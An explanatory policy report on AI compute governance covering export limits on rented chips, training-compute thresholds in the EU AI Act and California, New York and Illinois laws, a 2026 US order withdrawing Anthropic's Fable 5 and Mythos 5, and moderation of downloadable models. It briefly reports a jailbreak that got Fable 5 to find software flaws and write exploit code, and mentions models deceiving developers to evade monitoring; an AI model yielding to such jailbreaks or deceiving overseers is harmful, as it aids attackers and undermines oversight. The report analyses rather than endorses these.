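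Nvidia's limit is a percentage, while the limit in section 744.24 is a fixed amount. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 40,000 of them to Chinese companies and comply with Nvidia's policy, even though that is more than fifty times the limit in section 744.24. A small operator with 1,000 chips could rent 600 to a Chinese company without a licence under section 744.24 but would lose Nvidia as a supplier. Nvidia's policy on its own would therefore mainly hurt small, specialised providers and would not affect the largest suppliers of Chinese developers.

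Because Nvidia provides most of the world's AI computing power, its sales policy can affect a data centre almost as much as a law. Unlike a licensing decision, it comes with no legal procedure or published reasons for the operator. Nvidia has also announced that neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, must use its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. Eastland reports that the software can track processors' locations for American audits, but a chip's location doesn't reveal who is renting it.

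### The burden on data centres and their customers

The rule makes data centre operators investigate people they have no contract with. An operator may sell capacity to a reseller, which rents it to a software company, which trains a model for somebody else. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle the operator to ask who is at the end of this chain. The operator would then have to renegotiate those contracts, and customers can refuse.

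Katten advises operators to screen customers and their owners, get written statements of what the computing power is for, forbid resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. It also advises them to keep a running total of TPP across linked sites, and advises lenders to examine the customer list before they finance a data centre. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power used by Chinese customers from the rest. This would keep the totals apart but make it harder to move spare capacity to where it is needed.

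Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what these checks and limits cost. Much of the cost is fixed, so it burdens small providers most. The cheapest response for a provider with few Chinese customers is to turn them all away, including those far below the limit. Banks have often responded to customer-check rules this way, closing the accounts of whole groups of clients because investigating each one cost more than the account earned. A Chinese university that wants 50 chips might lose access even though the rule allows it to rent them. Data centres built mainly for Chinese companies can't simply turn those customers away, and must get a licence, find new customers quickly or leave chips idle.

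Checks of this kind also raise privacy objections. Egan and Heim's scheme would not require providers to read customers' data or code, and its threshold would exempt nearly all customers. The 2024 proposal was far more intrusive, because it would have required providers to collect identity details from every foreign customer, including someone renting a small server for a personal website. Section 744.24 has a threshold, but a data centre has to check who owns each of its customers to know whether it has crossed that threshold.

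The information also goes to more parties than in an ordinary customer check. A data centre in Germany has to tell its supplier enough about its customers for the supplier to satisfy BIS, and a customer there may not want an American company or the US government to know what it rents. European data law may protect the names of individual owners. Some customers will also worry about commercial secrets, since the supplier may be Nvidia, which has invested in several cloud companies that compete with the provider. Providers could reduce the problem by passing on only the total TPP used by companies from listed countries, with an independent auditor verifying the figures, but the rule requires information about the customer checks themselves.

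Because reporting under the Cloud Security Act is voluntary, a provider would have to decide for itself what looks suspicious. If it can report without penalty but fears blame for staying silent, it will probably report too much. A compulsory scheme with a published threshold is more predictable for customers, even though it covers more of them.

### Where the customers go

Chinese developers who lose their rented chips have few good replacements. They could rent in the United States, where section 744.24 doesn't apply, but Congress or BIS could close that gap at any time, so a company would be unwise to plan a two-year project around it. They could also use front companies, as some chip smugglers do, but the ownership checks are meant to catch this. BIS extended those checks to indirect control because it expected companies to restructure or spin off subsidiaries.

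The other possibility is to switch to chips that American law doesn't cover. These are mostly Chinese, since nearly all other advanced chips depend on American technology for their design or manufacture. A data centre in Malaysia could install Huawei's Ascend processors and rent them to Chinese customers without applying section 744.24. But in May 2025 BIS said it presumes several Ascend chips were made in breach of American export rules. Anyone in any country who buys, finances, services or even uses them therefore risks a violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). An operator that also wants Nvidia's chips has a strong reason to avoid Huawei's.

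Most of the switching will therefore probably happen inside China, where American penalties matter less but chips are scarce. At its expected 2026 output, Huawei would need about 14 months to replace all the computing power that Chinese companies were renting abroad at the end of 2025, and would have nothing left for its existing customers. Chinese companies won't have to replace all of it, because recommender systems are exempt and some companies will stay under the limit or get a licence.

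Those that do switch will be harder for the United States to influence. American officials can find out roughly how much computing power a Chinese developer uses on rented Nvidia chips in Johor, and can have the supply cut off, but they lose both abilities once the developer moves its software to Huawei's chips in Inner Mongolia. BIS can limit this loss of influence by granting some licences on condition that data centres report what their Chinese customers use. It has room to do so because it considers remote access case by case, while it still presumes denial for most direct sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies.

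## Legal duties triggered by large training runs

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois place duties on a developer once the total computation used to train a model, which the developer estimates in FLOP, exceeds a set compute threshold. The American limits on chips and rented computing power instead bind suppliers. The limit on rented chips applies to each data centre separately, whereas the compute thresholds apply to the whole training run, regardless of how many data centres it uses or where they are.

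### Estimating a training run

For a language model, the usual estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word. Running one token through the model takes 2 FLOP per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more FLOP per weight.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is over the EU's threshold of 10^25 but under the American states' threshold of 10^26, which Meta would have reached only with about 41 trillion tokens. For models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, developers count just that fraction, which can cut the estimate by a factor of ten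 or more.

A developer can do this sum before training starts, because it has already chosen the model's size and data. It can also estimate the total from its chips, as a cloud provider would. If Mistral's 3,800 chips are about as fast as Nvidia's B200 and run at 40% utilisation, they would pass the EU's threshold after about five weeks and the American one after eleven months.

### What the four laws require

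The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The three American states call a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

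| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, plus $500 million revenue for most duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
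| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same documents as California, a disclosure statement every two years, incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, and $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same documents as California, a disclosure statement every year, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly independent audits | From 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 2028 | Same as New York |

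The developer must explain in its safety framework how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk and how it protects unreleased weights. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which gives the text of the California law, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control.

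Developers below the revenue limit have much less to do. They publish a short report on each model that covers, for example, its languages and intended uses. The main fines in all three states apply only to large developers.

The duty to report incidents covers the theft of a developer's model weights only if the theft leads to injury, death or a catastrophe. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of late amendments, lawmakers limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A developer must still report a model that deceives it to get round its monitoring, even if no harm results, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

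New York's original bill covered only models that had passed 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), before lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's. The two states now require identical frameworks and reports on new models, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so a developer can use the same documents in both. But New York has also set up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make further rules.

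### Paperwork or delay

None of the four laws requires official approval before a developer trains or releases a model. In California, the developer can publish its report when it releases the model. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

New York and Illinois come closest to putting a condition on training. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. But under the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, the statement mainly lists the company's owners, offices and contacts. Officials have no grounds under the act for rejecting a complete statement, so in practice the requirement is a reporting duty. The fine for a missing statement is $1,000 a day,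 which is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure per second in the third quarter of 2026.

Illinois's audits won't delay a release either. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks once a year whether the developer has followed the rules on frameworks and reports, and assesses its internal controls. Nobody has to certify that a model is safe, so Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) overstates the auditor's role when it calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models". The audit could still uncover broken promises, because the auditor sees unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

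Under the state laws, a real delay is most likely to come from the developer's own framework. A developer that breaks its framework violates the law, so a company that promises not to release a model until certain safeguards work has to keep that promise. However, the company decides what to promise, and it can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's maximum fine of $1 million, which lawmakers cut from $10 million, equals about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending. A company in a close race might prefer to pay it, although the publicity could hurt the company more than the fine.

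The European Commission has stronger powers. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company with $50 billion in revenue up to $1.5 billion. The developer also has to test the model and address any risks it finds, which takes extra time if it would otherwise have skipped that work, but little if it already tests its models thoroughly.

For the largest developers, the direct costs are probably small. California's lawmakers state in SB 53 that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the laws, but no good public figure exists for the total bill. If it came to $50 million a year for Anthropic, that would be about 0.1% of what the company spends on compute and infrastructure at its recent rate, and by the delay formula it would delay the company by about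 seven hours.

The states' revenue limit largely spares smaller companies, for which such costs matter more. The EU has no such limit, so if Mistral Large 4 was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Mistral has the same basic duties as OpenAI.

### What a compute threshold misses

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI trained the model to reason before answering, and it does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. A training-compute threshold does not count this extra computation. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming.

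Microsoft researchers have suggested that o1-mini has about 100 billion weights, though Ball and Ramakrishnan caution that this may be wrong. A model of that size would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than ten times as many as Llama 3.1 used.

Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism doesn't apply to the laws that the states have since passed. They use "training compute" to mean only the computation used in pretraining, and note that later stages, such as reinforcement learning, once took about 1% of the total but may now take 10% to 20%. All three states count those stages. The laws don't count the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, which would be hard to count because a developer can't know in advance how long its customers will let the model run on a question.

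Developers and officials may also disagree about what belongs in the total. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, but California's SB 53 doesn't mention such computation. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion weights to generate 10 trillion tokens of training text. At 2 FLOP per weight per token, that takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 80% of the EU's threshold, before training begins. The developer might argue that none of it counts under SB 53.

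Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs and about models that keep learning after release. If states answer them differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Companies would also have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold, and officials would have to investigate how the companies had calculated their totals.

Distillation makes it easier to stay below the thresholds. A model with 30 billion weights and 5 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If a model with 400 billion weights generated those tokens, the EU would also count the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate them, and the total would still be half of the EU's threshold. None of the laws clearly counts the computation used to train the larger model. A developer could therefore give the smaller model much of the larger one's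 ability without taking on any of these duties.

A start-up that downloads a frontier model and trains it a little further probably escapes the American duties too. SB 53 counts the computation from the original training run towards the model's total, but defines a frontier developer by the computation the company itself has used or intends to use.

Spreading a training run over many data centres doesn't reduce its total compute, but it makes violations harder to detect. The laws depend heavily on developers reporting their own figures honestly.

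A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. As training runs grow, it covers models further behind the leading ones. Only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. And if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, in two years a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and have no duties under the American laws.

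### Updating the threshold and testing the model

Lawmakers expected the thresholds to need revision. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, and can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of users. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change. New York will publish recommendations from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

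Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold over time depends on its purpose. They have to keep raising it as training runs grow if it is meant to cover only the leading companies, but keep lowering it, as they would a cap, if it is meant to cover every model with some dangerous ability. California's lawmakers chose to cover the leading companies in SB 53, acknowledging that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks but leaving that problem to later legislation.

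A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities. Researchers also disagree about which test results should cause alarm, and a model's abilities are especially hard to assess while it is still in training.

These objections are weaker if compute determines who must run tests and the results determine what happens next. Current laws partly work this way. The American state laws require large developers to explain how they decide whether a model's abilities are dangerous, and a developer above the EU's threshold can argue to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. This approach still misses a capable model trained with less compute, unless the Commission designates it.

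### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies based on how much they spend, regardless of the size of their models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are developing AI at the frontier. Spending changes more slowly than training methods, so lawmakers would have to revise the trigger less often.

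They compare AI companies with banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous if the firm manages them badly. Drug regulators can approve one medicine at a time because a medicine doesn't usually change after it leaves the factory, but an AI developer can make a released model more dangerous by connecting it to new tools or by running hundreds of small models together. It can also fail to stop an employee from sabotaging its safety systems, a risk that doesn't depend on the size of any model.

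A law aimed at companies could require reports at regular intervals and before any major decision, so officials would not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. SB 53 leaves that judgement largely to developers, who must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a change is big enough to need another report.

The state laws already partly follow this approach, because they also require large developers to describe how they manage risks inside the company. But revenue is a poor measure of which companies are at the frontier, because a laboratory that raises billions of dollars from investors and sells nothing counts as small in all three states. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover such a laboratory.

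A company might try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law can already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. The state laws address the problem by adding up affiliates' revenue.

A harder objection is that dangerous models may become cheap. A company that trained one for $50 million would be far below the $1 billion limit, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. They mention strict rules on who may possess or use powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that such rules would work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI.

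Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open which duties lawmakers would attach to their approach, and those duties would determine how much it slowed developers. Their examples range from publishing safety information to oversight like that of nuclear power plants, which need site-specific operating licences and are continuously inspected. Under the strictest version, officials could stop a company from training a model at all, a power that none of the three state laws gives them.

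## Government permission to offer a hosted model

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, although neither Congress nor any state had passed a law requiring permission to offer a hosted model. The department used export law and formally required only a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users the requirement covered, so it switched the models off for everyone.

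### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block apparent help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

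Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told officials about the findings. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (reported in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

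A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reasons, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

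Export licensing suits a seller who knows the buyer's name and address. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality. It could have blocked most users abroad by internet address, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Checking the passports of account holders would not have been enough either, because many customers are companies. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a customer's foreign employees may use a model indirectly, through an internal tool that passes on their requests.

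On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", which Reddie describes as major American firms and government agencies, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, so nobody had to check individuals. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

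By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and when it blocks a request, Fable 5's users get an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. This extra blocking continued after the licence requirement ended, and so did government influence. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials to give more partners access to Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to do so. The headline of *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce".

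### A rule for one company

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a particular company, in writing and confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft, invite comments or apply the same requirement to competitors. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Mondaq calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

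The letter cited two provisions, and neither fits well. The first covers uses by the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, and Lutnick didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that even if this provision covers the models, it doesn't make using them an export.

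Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be treating as the export, with very different consequences.

| Controlled item | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Particular outputs, such as code for a cyberattack | Foreign users who obtain those outputs | The letter named the models, not any outputs |
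| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Export law has not usually covered online services |

Export law is best suited to controlling model weights. Its "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so an American developer could need a licence before a foreign engineer handles its weights. But a control limited to weights would have left Fable 5 online, and it might have kept away some of the engineers needed to repair the model's safeguards.

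The government could justify the shutdown only under the broadest reading, which treats any use as an export. Harvard Law Review considers that reading strained. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. BIS had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and Rozenshtein notes that this is why the House of Representatives voted for the Remote Access Security Act.

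The government's best counterargument is that distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Harvard Law Review compares this to software. The deemed-export rule explicitly excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a model controlled technology.

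Controlling particular outputs would avoid this problem, because a user does receive an answer. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. But an order on that basis would have had to name the controlled items, and its natural remedy would have been to block certain answers, which Fable 5's classifiers were already meant to do.

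Treasury sanctions offer another route, since the United States already forbids some cloud services to Russia. But sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify. The company Legion Legaltech made that argument in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

The November rule on rented chips faces a similar objection but has a stronger legal basis, because it formally regulates the supply of hardware. Anthropic shipped nothing to its users, so the June order had no comparable transaction to regulate.

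### The abandoned control on weights

The United States had already written a general rule for exporting model weights but never enforced it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the export control list, covering the weights of certain advanced closed models with both civilian and military uses, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. In May 2025 BIS officials were told not to enforce the rule, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

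BIS did not formally remove the entry from the regulations until 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. It also deleted a companion provision that extended the control to some weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight. The control on weights was therefore still published when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, but the government had promised not to use it, and the letter relied on other provisions.

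Enforcing 4E091 would not have stopped foreigners from using Fable 5, because the weights stayed on the provider's servers. It would have mattered if Anthropic had wanted to install the model in a foreign data centre. A list entry has an advantage over a letter, because a developer can read it before deciding where to host a model and whom to hire.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

OpenAI faced a similar restriction within weeks, when the US government asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic, but it was a request rather than a licence requirement, so OpenAI could refuse without committing an offence. If OpenAI agreed, a customer left off the list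 of partners would have no official decision to challenge.

Vetting customers one at a time lets officials keep a model from a suspect buyer without withdrawing it from everyone else. It works for a few dozen large companies but becomes slow for a mass-market product. If officials cleared 20 customers each working day, the first thousand would take ten weeks. Large firms that officials already know would probably come first, so their smaller competitors would wait longest.

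The federal government has also set up a pre-release review. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for voluntary testing of advanced models for cybersecurity risks. The White House briefed companies on the finished framework on 4 August, according to Park's *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* (2026). Developers give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, access to a model for 30 days. The framework covers only closed models, so a developer that plans to publish its weights can skip the review.

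Waiting for permission should do a developer little harm if it keeps training its next model while it waits. It can also submit the current model for review while its own safety tests are still running. Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers in the weeks before it launched Fable 5. The review might delay a launch by only days for a company that already does this.

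Because the review is voluntary and the executive order disclaims any licensing system, a developer can refuse to take part without breaking the law. But the Commerce Department could send it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, which gives developers a strong reason to cooperate. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work with their testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for government research.

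Taking part doesn't guarantee that the government will let a developer keep offering its model, either. The government had tested Fable 5's safeguards beforehand but still ordered the model's withdrawal three days after launch. A developer that cooperates voluntarily has to rely on officials' goodwill, because it has no decision from a statutory review to point to.

China requires providers to pass a security assessment and file their model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they offer it to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. That many approvals make the system a source of friction rather than a ban, and they take the number as proof that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. But the count doesn't show how long applicants waited, how many gave up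 or what they removed from their models to pass.

### What the interruption cost

Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout, so most customers had a fallback. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which left little time to build products that depended on it. Customers whose software automatically switched to the newest model were at greatest risk. Mondaq advised companies to find every internal tool that called either model and disable it or send its requests elsewhere.

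Foreign competitors used the shutdown in their marketing. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and promised access without borders, while Japan's Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose such controls, say the timing was no coincidence. But Z.ai can't have trained the model in a day, so the order could only have influenced its sales pitch and perhaps the release date.

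They also cite figures from OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Nearly all of that rise must have come before the order, because their article appeared on 1 July, when the shutdown had just ended. The figures show that OpenRouter's customers were already willing to use Chinese models, many of which cost much less, but provide almost no evidence that the order drove customers away.

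Damage to trust could still show up later if foreign companies and governments decline to sign contracts. A government choosing a model for its tax office now has to consider that the US government might abruptly cut off access. Singapore's national model already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, but Graylin and Rosenwasser don't show that the order caused any country to switch.

They overstate their argument about staff when they say that a ban on foreign nationals shuts out most engineers at American laboratories because up to 70% of the technical staff are foreign-born. Export law doesn't treat US citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other. The share who lost access was therefore smaller, though losing even a fifth of its research staff would be serious for a company trying to fix its safeguards quickly.

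### Speed, secrecy and fairness

The argument for acting first is that a cyberattack can spread in hours and the government can always restore access later. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) calls a fast, sweeping suspension "the conservative move", with the technical dispute to follow. On 12 June, officials had a report of a bypass in a model that shared its underlying abilities with Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The officials couldn't know how much further the bypass might go. Publishing a draft rule and waiting for comments would have taken far longer and might have drawn attackers' attention to the weakness.

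Anthropic's later tests suggest that the jailbreak posed little danger, although Sacks had described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Every model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. If that is right, the shutdown withheld only what an attacker could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

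The government can more easily justify keeping details of the fault from the public than from Anthropic, which needed them to fix it. Yet Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company also warns that withdrawing models for such faults across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can prevent all jailbreaks.

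The choice of target also raised suspicions. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans in mid-June for similar controls on other models of comparable ability. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier blacklisting, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The later request to OpenAI makes a purely personal motive less likely, but the standard is still missing. The executive order had called for a benchmarking process to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) considers it almost certain that officials had not finished this process when they acted.

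Anthropic doesn't object to the government having such a power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month that officials should be able to block a model if an independent assessment finds its risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism. Forecast International thinks a legal challenge by the company would be weaker because Amodei had helped make even excessive concern about AI and national security seem reasonable.

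The need for speed justifies an order lasting a few days better than one that runs "until further notice". Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately but make the order lapse after, say, a week unless they give the developer their evidence and an independent reviewer agrees. Congress would also need a standard for which faults are serious enough to justify suspension. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure. Officials may reasonably hesitate to adopt this scale, because the companies writing it have an interest in keeping their models on sale.

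## Hosting platforms and licences for downloadable models

The US government could shut down Claude Fable 5 because its weights had stayed on servers Anthropic controlled. An open-weight model cannot be shut down this way, so a government that wants to slow its spread has to work through the websites that distribute copies, the cloud companies that run them, or the licence terms its developer chose.

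### What a platform can do

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examines three hosting platforms: Hugging Face, the software-sharing site GitHub, and Civitai, which specialises in image-generation models. It finds that platforms hesitate to remove a model that has any beneficial use, and usually prefer to make it harder to access. The table lists the measures the paper describes, from weakest to strongest.

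| Measure | Example | Who can still get the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rank it lower in search | Hugging Face's policy allows this | Anyone with the link |
| Switch off the online demo | Hugging Face proposed this for GPT-4chan | Anyone who can run a model |
| Block automated downloads | GitHub does this for code used in active attacks | Anyone who downloads it by hand |
| Require an account | GitHub did this for a face-swapping tool | Anyone who registers |
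| Require contact details and consent to terms | StarCoder, a programming model | Anyone who fills in the form |
| Admit only approved email addresses | Meta's Llama 2 | Approved users and anyone they share it with |
| Remove it | GPT-4chan, in the end | Anyone who already has a copy |

In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model called GPT-4chan on more than 130 million posts from one of the internet's most hateful message boards. Hugging Face's chief executive first offered to keep it online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demo. The company then blocked access altogether because its staff couldn't find a way to limit the model to researchers.

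Most of these measures deter only casual users. Hugging Face didn't verify the contact details users gave, so Gorwa and Veale suggest that the form might be "friction theatre". Civitai sent some models for human review before release, but only if the uploader had labelled them as depicting a real person or a child, which someone who wants to make illegal images is unlikely to do.

Withdrawing a downloadable model doesn't delete the copies people already have. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that produced fake nude pictures of women, withdrew it after a public outcry. Other programmers rebuilt it and posted their versions on GitHub. GitHub took those down, but Gorwa and Veale still found several copies there in autumn 2023.

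The prospect of removal can also make people copy a model sooner. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading every celebrity model on his list in case they disappeared. Civitai later sold members a private storage service that let them keep access to models the site had deleted.

### Civitai under pressure from payment companies

Civitai, a large hosting platform, removed models in bulk in 2025. Before these changes began, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted over 34,000 models on the site labelled "celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted identifiable women. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found a similar number, 33,804, or about 15% of the files it surveyed. Most such files are adapters, small add-ons that teach a general image model one face or style.

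The pressure on Civitai came mainly from payment companies. In April 2025 it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also stopped people from earning money on the likenesses of real people and made that material harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor and had to suspend card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

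On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, however innocent. It called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the removal had to be complete within the week (*Policy Update*, 2025). It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). A competitor, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also under pressure from payment processors (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

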